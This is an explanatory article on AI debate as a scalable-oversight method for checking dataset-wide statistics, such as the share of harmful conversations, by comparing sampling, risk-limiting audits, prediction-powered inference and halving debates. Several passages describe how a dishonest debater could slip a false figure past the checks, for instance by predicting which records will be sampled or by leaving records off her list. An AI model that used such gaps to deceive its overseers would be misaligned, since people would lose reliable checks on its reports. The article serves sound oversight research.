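# Using AI debate to check averages and counts over large datasets

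## Debate and claims about a whole dataset

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge's verdict decides which one receives the reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* to address what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of how people with limited time and skill can give accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are.

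Many claims that a judge might want to settle by debate are statistics, such as the average of some quantity over a million records or the share of those records with some property. Nobody can read a million records, so the judge needs the debaters' help. But the original form of debate suits arguments that depend on one disputed point, and a statistic rarely depends on any one record.

### The debate game

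In the simplest form of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, with instructions that are roughly to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The contest is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to let the other's mistake pass. Irving and colleagues meant the debates for training, after which the system can answer without a debate. To save human time during training, they suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates.

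The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who lies loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honesty. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and later experiments support their caution. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped on code and logic tasks only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's statements instead of accepting them on trust. The kind of judge also seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result in its title from experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries. That result weakens the case for using a model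 in place of the human judge.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At each turn a debater picks the one reply most likely to win, and a debater who switches to another argument, as Alice would by suddenly proposing Hawaii, concedes. The complete case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows a single path through it, so Alice and Bob never go through the beaches and the weather. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can guess from one game which of two Go professionals is better. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a recursive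 form of debate as typical. In this form, the debaters zoom in on one sub-problem after another along a single branch, and the human judges only the last one.

Irving and colleagues asked what debate could settle in theory, with perfect play and the human judge replaced by an algorithm H whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. If only Alice speaks, the answer is yes when there is a statement x with H(q, x) = 1. If Bob may reply, the answer is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes counting the members of an enormous set, provided that a single member is easy to check.

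So debate can in principle check aggregate claims, though the argument puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats the step from this theorem to human supervision as tempting rather than established, and argues that learning should be central to the theory.

### Why a mean is awkward

Suppose Alice claims that none of a million conversations is harmful. Bob can refute her by producing one harmful conversation, and the judge only has to read that one. The holiday question works the same way, since one better destination refutes the claim that Alaska is best. Irving and colleagues point out that two statements are enough for that question, however many destinations exist, if the judge can compare any two.

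Suppose Alice claims that 2 percent of the conversations are harmful. If Bob shows a harmful one, Alice will agree and count it among her 2 percent, and Bob will likewise agree if she shows a harmless one. Each conversation changes the share by only a millionth, so the examples they pick barely help determine whether it is 2 or 3 percent. The debaters also choose what to show, so even a hundred harmful conversations in a row from Bob may reflect only his skill at searching.

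The rule that keeps debates short makes this worse. A debater wins by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's points, even if all the others are sound. This rule works poorly for an argument that combines many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater overstated that confidence. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

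Debate can check sums and averages because they are additive. Alice gives the total and a figure for each of several parts of the dataset, and these figures have to add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the parts must be false too. Bob names a false part, and the debate continues inside it. Irving and colleagues held that this procedure, in which one player states a summary and the other challenges any piece of it, works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition. They did not know whether it gives the right outcome in general. They also noted that a debate about the mean of a large dataset needs at least logarithmic depth.

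Debate also requires that the judge see the actual record, rather than a debater's account of it, when the debate reaches a single record. As Irving and colleagues put it, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Where such claims arise

The most direct case is the share of an AI system's conversations that go wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that 0.076 percent, or about 1,140 conversations, had severe "reality distortion potential", where the assistant confirms a delusion, for example, or makes up information. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale, with no person reading the 1.5 million.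 On an evaluation set labelled by humans, over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating.

That is a reasonable check of the rater, but a loose one for a figure this small. If a human would rate a conversation moderate and the model rates it severe, the two still count as agreeing within one level. If the model wrongly rated one in a thousand of the other conversations as severe, those errors alone would outnumber the 1,140. The confidence intervals that Sharma and colleagues give for their rates account for sampling error but not for rating errors. An opponent who could dispute individual ratings before a human judge would target those rating errors.

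Companies also estimate such rates before a release. OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write a new final reply to each. A model judge then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compared the resulting rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applies the same idea to real traffic across four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for one of them the predictions were fixed before the outcome was known. Safety arguments can also depend on such a rate. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which a developer must show that a system errs in at most a certain fraction of its outputs and that the setting can tolerate that fraction.

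Claims about a whole dataset can also come from research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a project in quantitative social science. The agent's paper depends on a modelling assumption, which a reader would accept if a majority of the correct, published papers in the field supported it. Each published paper yields one small claim, that the paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the large claim is a vote over all the small ones.

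Li and colleagues contrast two ways the agent might claim that a majority of the papers supports its side. If it claims two thirds of them, it must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers before the majority disappears. If it claims 50 out of 99, one misread paper is enough, so a critic has little choice but to check all 50.

Imitative generalisation, a training scheme of Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, has an aggregate claim at its core. The aim is to give people the benefit of what a model can learn from more data than they could ever study. The scheme searches for a body of hypotheses z, ideally in a form that people can understand, with the highest score

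log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every example x with label y in the training set. People, or models that imitate them, judge how plausible z is and how likely a label is if z is true. Suppose that every husky in a set of dog photographs stands on snow. "White pixels in the lower half" then fits the labels as well as "a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf", and only the human sense of plausibility favours the second. A judge can assess one term of the sum, but a claim that one z beats another concerns all of them. Log-likelihoods also have no lower bound, so a single badly predicted example can outweigh thousands of others, which cannot happen when every record counts as 0 or 1.

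### A running example

For example, suppose a company holds 1,048,576 conversations between users and its AI system. This number is 2 to the power 20, so it can be halved repeatedly without a remainder. The judge would consider each conversation either harmful or not, and the company will withdraw the system if more than 2.5 percent are harmful. Alice claims that 2 percent are harmful, or about 20,972 conversations. The true share is 3 percent, or about 31,457, so her figure leaves out about 10,500 harmful conversations. If the company believed her, it would wrongly keep the system in use, and Bob's task is to prevent this.

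The phrase "in the judge's opinion" means that the true share is the one the judge would arrive at after reading everything. Theorists model this judgment with an oracle, a source that answers single questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. Write O(i) = 1 if the judge would call conversation i harmful and O(i) = 0 if not; the true share is the sum of all O(i) divided by 1,048,576. In the framework of Li and colleagues, both the debaters and the judge can query the oracle. Unlike any human judge's answers, the oracle's are always consistent and unaffected by fatigue.

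An item judgement is one answer from the judge about one conversation. If each one takes a minute, reading the whole dataset would take about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work.

A debate's width is the number of parts Alice divides the data into at each step, and its depth is the number of steps from the whole dataset to one conversation. For example, Alice might divide 1,048,576 conversations into 1,024 batches of 1,024 and state the harmful share of each batch. Bob disputes the share for one batch, Alice marks every conversation in that batch as harmful or harmless, and Bob disputes one of her marks. The judge then reads that conversation. This debate has a width of 1,024 and a depth of 2. In general, a debate of width q and depth d divides the dataset into q^d single conversations. Here q^d must equal 1,048,576, so a width of 2 requires 20 steps and a width of 1,048,576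 requires one.

The margin is the distance between the claimed figure and the value at which the decision changes. Here it is half a percentage point, or about 5,243 conversations, while Alice's actual error is a full point. Had she claimed 2.49 percent, the margin would have shrunk to about 105 conversations, and her claim would resemble the one about 50 papers out of 99. The margin also helps distinguish two tasks a protocol might have, catching every false figure or catching only those that lead to the wrong decision. If Alice claimed 2.9 percent, her figure would be false but the decision would still be right, so a protocol would have to catch her only under the first task.

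Four quantities make it possible to compare protocols on this example. The first is the number of rounds, where a round is one statement by Alice and one challenge by Bob. The second is the number of item judgements, which measures the judge's effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, instead count every bit that the judge inspects, in the data or in the transcript, and arrive at around 20 for an input of a million bits. But in their main construction, nearly all of those bits only identify the step that Bob disputes. A person can see that at a glance, while judging a conversation takes much longer.

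The third quantity is the amount of work the debaters do. To state the share honestly, Alice has to predict the judge's verdict on every conversation, and Bob may have to do the same to find the false part. The study of Claude.ai conversations shows that classifying a million conversations with a model is feasible, but other problems have far larger trees. Li and colleagues mention an earlier protocol that needs only one query to the oracle but still takes time proportional to q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

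The last consideration is the chance of a wrong verdict, in which Alice loses when her figure is right or wins when it is false. At one extreme, the judge reads the whole dataset without any debaters. This takes 1,048,576 item judgements, and she never errs as long as the oracle is a fair model of her. At the other extreme, she accepts Alice's figure without judging any items and is wrong whenever Alice is.

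## Checking a mean by random sampling, without a debate

The judge can check Alice's claim about the harmful share by reading a random sample of the 1,048,576 conversations. This requires neither Bob nor a debate, so a debate about a mean is only worth holding if it takes the judge less work than sampling or catches errors that sampling would miss.

### Drawing conversations at random

Suppose the judge draws n conversations, each equally likely, and works out the harmful share among them. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how often such a sample misleads her. If every record has a value between a and b, and the true mean is μ, then for any distance ε

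P(sample mean − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

The same limit applies to samples that come out too low. A harmful conversation counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so here b − a = 1. The bound also holds when the judge never draws the same record twice (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013, *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*).

To tell 2 percent from 3 percent, the judge could accept Alice's figure whenever the sample share falls below 2.5 percent. The judge then errs only if the sample is off by at least half a percentage point, so ε = 0.005. Setting the bound to 5 percent gives n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.005²), or about 60,000 conversations.

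That is far more than she needs. Hoeffding's bound has to cover every possible set of values between 0 and 1, including an even split of zeros and ones, where samples vary most. Harmful conversations are rare, so their share varies much less from sample to sample. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account by using the variance σ² of the records:

P(sample mean − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ² + (2/3)(b − a)ε)).

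At a true share of 3 percent, σ² is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, and n falls to about 7,400.

Both bounds are still cautious, and a direct calculation comes closer to the real requirement. In a large sample the harmful share follows roughly a normal distribution with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share. It lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above p only 5 percent of the time, and equally rarely that far below. The judge therefore wants a cut-off that lies 1.645 standard deviations above 2 percent and also 1.645 below 3 percent:

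0.02 + 1.645 √(0.02 × 0.98 / n) = 0.03 − 1.645 √(0.03 × 0.97 / n).

The solution is n = (1.645 × (0.1400 + 0.1706) / 0.01)², or about 2,600. In a sample of that size, the judge expects 52 harmful conversations if Alice is right and 78 if the true share is 3 percent, so she rejects Alice's claim if she finds more than about 64. Reading the sample takes her about 43 hours at a minute per conversation.

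The size of the dataset hardly affects how many conversations the judge has to read, which would still be 2,600 if there were a billion conversations instead of a million. Robert Serfling showed in 1974 that Hoeffding's bound improves when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole, but for 2,600 conversations out of a million the gain is only about a quarter of a percent.

n grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two shares. Telling 2 percent from the company's limit of 2.5 percent takes about 9,500 item judgements. If Alice had claimed 2.49 percent, telling that from 2.5 percent would take 26 million draws, which is 25 times the number of conversations. Drawing no conversation twice would reduce this to about a million, but that is still 96 percent of the dataset, so sampling would save the judge little work.

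### Labels stated before the draw

The judge can do much better if Alice first publishes a label L(i) for every conversation i, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Anyone can add up the labels and confirm that they come to the 20,972 she claims. The judge draws conversations at random only after this check, and compares her own verdicts O(i) with Alice's labels.

If Alice's total is false, some of the labels behind it must be false too. Each false label moves the total by exactly one, so

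number of false labels = Σ |O(i) − L(i)| ≥ |Σ O(i) − Σ L(i)|.

The right-hand side is about 10,485, or 1 percent of the dataset. A random draw therefore hits a false label with probability at least 0.01, and n draws all miss with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. This bound drops below 5 percent once n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 checks are enough, which take about five hours.

For a small gap g, the same calculation gives roughly 3/g checks, since ln 20 is about 3. Halving the gap therefore doubles the number of checks, whereas in plain sampling it quadruples it. In a plain sample, the judge has to notice a small excess of harmful conversations in a count that varies by chance even when Alice is right; a sample that should contain 52 can easily contain 60. The chance variation in the share shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting half the gap requires four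 times the sample. With labels, an honest and accurate Alice produces no mismatches, so the judge only has to find one, which takes 1/g draws on average.

This works only if Alice cannot predict which conversations the judge will read. If she knew which 299 they were, she could label those correctly and put all her false labels elsewhere.

Rejecting Alice at the first mismatch is also too strict, because the rule tests her labels rather than her total. Suppose her total is exactly right but one label in a thousand is false, with false alarms and misses cancelling out. Then 299 checks find a mismatch 26 percent of the time, and the rule rejects Alice even though she is essentially honest. Real models make far more errors. The model that rated Claude.ai conversations for Sharma and colleagues differed from the human rating by more than one level in up to 5 percent of the test cases. A practical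 test has to let errors in opposite directions offset each other, as election audits and prediction-powered inference both do.

### Election audits

A voting machine reads each paper ballot and stores its reading as a cast vote record, and the reported result is the sum of these records. The records correspond to Alice's labels, and the ballots to the conversations. In a ballot-comparison risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random, read them, and compare each one with its record. The risk limit is the largest chance of confirming a wrong outcome that the officials will accept.

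Auditors score each mismatch between a machine record and its paper ballot by its effect on the margin between winner and loser. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) counts an overstatement of two votes if the record shows a vote for the reported winner and the paper shows one for the loser. If the record shows no vote and the paper shows one for the loser, the overstatement is one vote. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) counts errors that took votes from the reported winner as negative, so they offset overstatements. If a record has no corresponding ballot, auditors treat the missing ballot as a vote for the loser.

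The auditors use these counts to compute a P-value, which is roughly the largest chance of getting a sample this favourable to the reported winner if that candidate had really lost. They stop once the P-value is at or below the risk limit, and otherwise draw more ballots. Repeating an ordinary significance test as the sample grows would give favourable results by luck far too often, so the audit methods correct for the repeated testing.

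The reasoning behind the 299 checks also applies to the number of ballots an election audit needs. Officials divide the margin in votes by the number of ballot cards to get the "diluted margin" m. One misread card changes the margin by at most two votes, so the reported outcome can be wrong only if at least a fraction m/2 of the cards were misread. At a risk limit of 3 percent, and with no mismatches in the sample, the audit needs ln(1/0.03) / (m/2), or about 7.0/m, ballots. Estimates by the Colorado Secretary of State fit 7.3/m, which is slightly higher because the method allows for a few errors.

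One of those estimates is for a Republican primary for governor with 1,073,075 records, almost the size of Alice's dataset. The diluted margin was 3.74 percent, and the estimated sample was 195 ballots. For another statewide contest with about twice that margin, the estimate was 95 ballots. For an Adams County contest with a slightly narrower margin of 3.47 percent, it was 210, although the county had only 57,962 records. Samples in completed audits are about as small. In November 2024, officials examined 131 of 458,224 cards at a 3 percent risk limit and found no discrepancy in the audited contests, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2024).

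Officials also make sure that nobody can change the records to fit the sample. The Colorado Secretary of State publishes hash values of the record files, which are short fingerprints that would change if anyone altered a file. The random seed used to select the ballots comes from a public meeting. In 2025 the counties finished counting on November 14, the state held this meeting on November 17, and the counties completed the audit two days later (Colorado Department of State, *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete*, 2025).

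The record list must also be complete. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that a comparison audit stays within its risk limit as long as there are at least as many records as ballots. Alice could cheat by leaving harmful conversations off her list, so the judge has to know the total number of conversations independently of her.

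Some states keep only totals for batches of ballots. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports that officials recounted 401 whole batches by hand in Georgia's audit of June 2026. Checking whole batches takes much more work. If Alice stated only the totals of 1,024 batches of 1,024 conversations, 11 false totals could account for her whole error. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of those batches, the judge would have to draw about 240 batches and read roughly a quarter of a million conversations.

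Stark (2023) avoids recounting whole batches by constructing records for single ballots that agree with the batch totals. For a presidential election in California, he estimates that auditors would need to check about 70 ballots this way, compared with about 26,700 if they recounted whole batches, provided the reported results are accurate. If Alice likewise labeled every conversation in a batch with the batch's average, say 0.02, even honest labels would never match the judge's verdicts, which are always 0 or 1. The estimate would then again have the chance variation of plain sampling.

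Auditors make mistakes too. The Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists audit boards entering the wrong choice or fetching the wrong ballot among the probable causes of mismatches. A rule that rejects a result at the first mismatch would have thrown out correct results because of these mistakes.

### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

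An audit tests a reported result. The company may instead want its own estimate of the harmful share, from a model's labels that everyone knows to be imperfect. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) provide a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. A model f labels a large number N of records, a person labels a random sample of n, and the estimate of the true mean θ is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

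The first sum runs over the large set and gives the average of the model's labels. The second runs over the small set, where Yᵢ is the human label, and measures the model's average error, which the formula then subtracts. The 95 percent confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. With human labels alone it would be the sample mean ± 1.96 √(σ²(Y)/n). If N is very large, the term with N almost vanishes, and the saving depends on how much less the model's errors vary than the human labels do. No assumption about the model's accuracy is necessary, but the human-labelled records must come from the same population as the rest, and nobody may have used them to build the model.

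Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six problems for which they already had the true labels. For each problem, they counted how many labels it took to reject a particular null hypothesis at the 95 percent level.

| Problem | Labels needed with model predictions | Labels needed without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| Galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 | 58% |
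| Gene expression | 764 | 900 | 15% |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Income | 177 | 282 | 37% |

The galaxy problem is close to Alice's. Volunteers had classified images of galaxies, and a vision model predicted their answers. The hypothesis to reject was that at most 20 percent of galaxies have spiral arms. In all six problems, the interval computed from the model's predictions without the correction did not contain the true value.

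These savings are all less than a factor of three, whereas going from 2,600 item judgements to 299 saves a factor of almost nine. But the 299 checks rely on honest labels matching the judge's verdicts perfectly, and prediction-powered inference doesn't need that. If Alice's false labels are all harmful conversations that she marked as harmless, the variance of her errors is about 0.0099, compared with 0.0291 for the judge's verdicts. With prediction-powered inference, the judge then needs about a third as many item judgements for an interval of the same width.

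For rare properties a model can even make the estimate worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of the estimator for yes-or-no labels. With m human labels and a very large number of model labels, it is close to

[(1 − θ)(1 − q₀) + θ(1 − q₁) − (θ − p)²] / m,

where p is the share that the model flags, q₁ the fraction of harmful conversations it catches and q₀ the fraction of harmless ones it correctly clears. Take θ = 0.03 and q₁ = 0.8. If the model clears 99 percent of the harmless conversations, the bracket comes to 0.0157, about half the 0.0291 for human labels alone. If it clears 97 percent, the bracket rises to 0.0346, and the judge would do better to ignore the model. Harmless conversations are so numerous that a 3 percent false-alarm rate produces almost as many false alarms as there are harmful conversations.

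One remedy is to give the model's labels less weight. The estimator in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) multiplies every model label by a number λ, and the right λ guarantees a variance no higher than that of human labels alone. In the example with 97 percent, the best λ is about 0.45 and reduces the bracket to 0.019, a third below the human-only value. Another remedy is to choose which records people label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shortens the interval by choosing how many human labels to collect for each type of response, and finds that a sufficiently accurate model judge then beats human-only evaluation.

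These corrections have also reached commercial use. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search rankings, where people judge individual documents but the score is for a whole query, and tests it on a live comparison of two versions of a product. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a comparison of two AI systems is more fragile than a score for one, because a model judge may err more often on one system's outputs than on the other's.

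The interval formula can mislead when false labels are rare. If the judge checks only 100 of Alice's labels, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is false. The estimated variance of the errors is then zero, and the formula gives Alice's 2 percent plus or minus 0.03 points, although the true share is 3 percent. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few mismatches. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that don't need it. The exact calculation from the previous pages shows that 100 checks without a mismatch rule out only a false-label rate above about 3 percent.

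### Where a random sample is not enough

Sampling is an easy way to check Alice's claim of 2 percent. If the company only wants to be sure that the true share is not above 2.5 percent, the gap is half a percentage point and the judge needs 598 checks of Alice's labels, or ten hours of reading. A debate could hardly save enough time to justify a second debater.

If the claim is 2.49 percent, the margin is a hundredth of a percentage point and the number of checks rises to about 30,000, which takes 500 hours. In the extreme case, a single false label changes the decision, as one misread paper does in Li and colleagues' example of 50 out of 99. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one false label among a million, the judge has to read 95 percent of the conversations.

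Rare events cause the same difficulty, because when a share is tiny, the gaps to be detected are tiny too. Sharma and colleagues estimated the rate of severe reality distortion potential at 0.076 percent. Checking whether the true rate is twice that would take about 20,700 item judgements by plain sampling, and about 3,900 with labels stated in advance. If only one of the million conversations had helped someone to build a weapon, 299 random draws would have a 0.03 percent chance of finding it, whereas in a debate Bob could show it to the judge.

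When the company asks for a share, no record counts for more than one. If it asks instead for the average financial loss per conversation, one loss of 10 million dollars raises the average by about 9.50 dollars, and Alice can hide that loss with a single false label. If values lie between a and b, a gap of g guarantees only that a fraction g/(b − a) of the labels is false, so the number of checks grows to about 3(b − a)/g. Without labels, the sample size required by Hoeffding's bound grows with the square of the range. The log-likelihoods in imitative generalisation have no lower limit, so neither formula gives a number for them. Sampling influential records more often helps if someone can say in advance how much each record could affect the average.

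These figures also assume that judging one item takes a minute. If the records are scientific papers and the judge needs three hours to check each one, 299 checks take about 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Prediction-powered inference helps only modestly with such records. In the Amazon, where people had collected labels largely through expensive field visits, it reduced the number of labels needed from 35 to 21. A halving debate needs only one item judgement, whatever the gap, provided that Bob can find the false part at every step.

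## The halving debate

In a halving debate, Bob's search for a false part replaces the random draw. Alice splits the disputed set in two at each step until a single record remains for the judge. Irving and colleagues introduced the procedure using a question with an exact answer, the number of primes in a range.

### Counting primes

A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, even if it has hundreds of digits. But there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits, and for large n nobody can test them all. In the debate, Alice states how many primes are below some limit x and how many are below x/2. The difference is her count for the upper half. If her count for the whole range is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then states the count up to the middle of that half, and so on.

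For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18. She says correctly that 11 of them are below 32, so she has to claim 8 between 32 and 63, where there are only 7. Bob names the upper half. Alice now tells the truth about the numbers from 32 to 47 and claims 4 primes from 48 to 63 instead of 3, so Bob names that range. Four rounds later they reach a single number, say 57, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 times 19, so Alice loses.

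This debate takes six rounds because 64 is 2 to the power 6. A debate over all numbers of up to 200 bits would take 200 rounds. The judge only adds and subtracts during the debate and tests one number at the end. Alice's best strategy is to state the true count at the start, because then she can tell the truth about every half and Bob has no winning reply.

### The same debate about a mean

Irving and colleagues extend this to the mean of a large dataset. The debaters compute the means of smaller and smaller subsets until they reach a single record. If every record is either 0 or 1, the mean is the share of 1s, and Alice can give the number of 1s instead, which is easier to add.

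Take 16 conversations, six of which the judge would call harmful. A 1 stands for a harmful conversation.

| Conversations | The judge's verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 5–8 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 9–12 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 13–16 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Alice claims that only four are harmful. That is 25 percent instead of 37.5, so her share is 12.5 percentage points too low. The debate could go like this, with the true counts in brackets:

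| Step | Alice on the first half | Alice on the second half | Errors of the two shares, in points | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8: 3 (2) | 9–16: 1 (4) | +12.5 and −37.5 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12: 1 (2) | 13–16: 0 (2) | −25 and −50 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–14: 0 (1) | 15–16: 0 (1) | −50 and −50 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15: 0 (1) | 16: 0 (0) | −100 and 0 | 15 |

The judge reads conversation 15 and finds it harmful, although Alice called it harmless, so Alice loses.

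In the first step Alice overstated one half, which forced her to understate the other by even more. Bob could also have won among conversations 1 to 8, where the debate would have ended at a harmless conversation that Alice had to call harmful. From step 3 on, Alice had to claim zero for every part of conversations 13 to 16, because she had already claimed that none of them was harmful.

The next table shows the running example at the start and after some of its 20 steps.

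| Steps taken | Conversations in dispute | Harmful, according to Alice | Actually harmful | Error of the share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 20,972 | 31,457 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 10,600 | 15,900 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 5,200 | 8,100 | 1.11 |
| 17 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 19 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

In the first step, Alice gives 10,372 for the other half, so her figures for the two halves add up to her total. The true number for that half is 15,557, which makes her figure slightly less wrong than the one she gives for the half Bob picks.

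The judge has to assess only one item, instead of the 299 that a random check of Alice's labels would take, and the advantage is greatest for small errors. If a single false label puts Alice's count off by one, her share is initially off by about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. This error doubles each time Bob names the half with the false label, and it reaches 100 percentage points after 20 doublings.

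### Why the error cannot shrink

Write m(S) for the mean that Alice claims for a set S, μ(S) for the true mean, and e(S) = m(S) − μ(S) for her error. Alice divides S into equal halves A and B. The true means satisfy

μ(S) = (μ(A) + μ(B)) / 2,

and the judge only accepts claims that satisfy the same equation,

m(S) = (m(A) + m(B)) / 2.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

e(S) = (e(A) + e(B)) / 2.

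So the error of the whole is the average of the errors of the halves. An average cannot be further from zero than both of the numbers it comes from, which means that

max(|e(A)|, |e(B)|) ≥ |e(S)|.

The worse half is therefore at least as wrong as the whole. If Bob names the worse half at every step, the claim about the last record is at least as wrong as Alice's original claim. For a yes-or-no record, Alice's label and the judge's verdict are each 0 or 1, so if they differ, they differ by 1. Even a tiny error in the original claim then leads to a plainly false label.

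The two parts do not have to be equal. If they are unequal, the error of the whole is the average of the parts' errors, weighted by size, and the same conclusion follows. Splitting the data into more than two parts also works, and makes the debate shorter. But the last step depends on yes-or-no records. If the judge rates harm from 0 to 100, an initial error of one point guarantees an error of only one point at the end, which she could easily overlook.

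The proof shows that a worse half exists, but it does not tell Bob which half that is. If he tossed a coin at every step, the debate would end at a random conversation, so the average error would stay the same. In the running example, Alice's last label would be too low by 0.01 on average. Since a single label can only be wrong by 1 in either direction, this guarantees Bob a win in only about 1 percent of debates. He would do no better than if he checked one of Alice's labels at random. With yes-or-no records, he can win from any false half, not just the worse one, but he still has to know that it is false. Li and colleagues note that a Bob with limited computing power may be unable to refute a dishonest argument that Alice can produce easily.

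Alice needs accurate labels as well. If her total is right only because she has wrongly called one conversation harmful and another harmless, and the two are in different halves, her counts for both halves are false and Bob can defeat a correct total. If the company only wants to know whether the share is above 2.5 percent, she can avoid this by claiming a ceiling of 26,214 harmful conversations instead of an exact count. Her ceilings for the two halves have to add up to the ceiling for the whole, so if the true count exceeds the ceiling for the whole, it also exceeds the ceiling for at least one half. When the halving reaches a single conversation, its ceiling is 0 or 1, and Alice loses only if she gave 0 to a harmful one. If she believes 20,972 conversations are harmful, she can also give a ceiling of 1 to 5,242 others she is unsure about.

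Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for any computation made of AND and OR gates. The debaters start at the final output and work down to a single input bit. At each gate, a debater who claims that an AND gate outputs 0 must pick an input to it that is 0, and one who claims that an OR gate outputs 1 must pick an input that is 1. An honest debater can always do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if an answer depends on all n input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits of the input and debate combined, or 20 bits for a million conversations. The dispute could come down to any of the conversations, and reading ℓ bits can lead the judge to at most 2^ℓ different places.

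### What the judge has to verify

The proof relies on four facts that the judge cannot take from either debater on trust:

1. The two parts have no conversation in common and together make up the disputed set. Otherwise Alice could leave 10,485 harmful conversations out of both halves and tell the truth about the rest.
2. The counts for the two parts add up to the count for the set. Each must also be a whole number, because otherwise Alice could give every conversation a label of 0.02.
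3. The conversation in front of the judge is the one Bob named, in its original form. Alice would gain by showing a harmless one in place of a harmful one, and Bob would gain by editing a harmless one to look worse.
4. Alice's label for that conversation matches the judge's own verdict.

Only the fourth check takes human judgement. A computer can do the addition, and it can also do the first and third checks if the debaters name their subsets precisely and cannot alter the records.

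### Naming the halves

Besides the length of the debate, Irving and colleagues name the drawback that the debaters need a way to specify subsets that the human understands. Number ranges are the simplest way. If every conversation has a number from 1 to 1,048,576, Alice can divide the dataset into 1 to 524,288 and 524,289 to 1,048,576. Anyone can see that these ranges cover every conversation without overlapping. The judge learns nothing about the conversations from such a range, but she only needs to know which ones belong to it.

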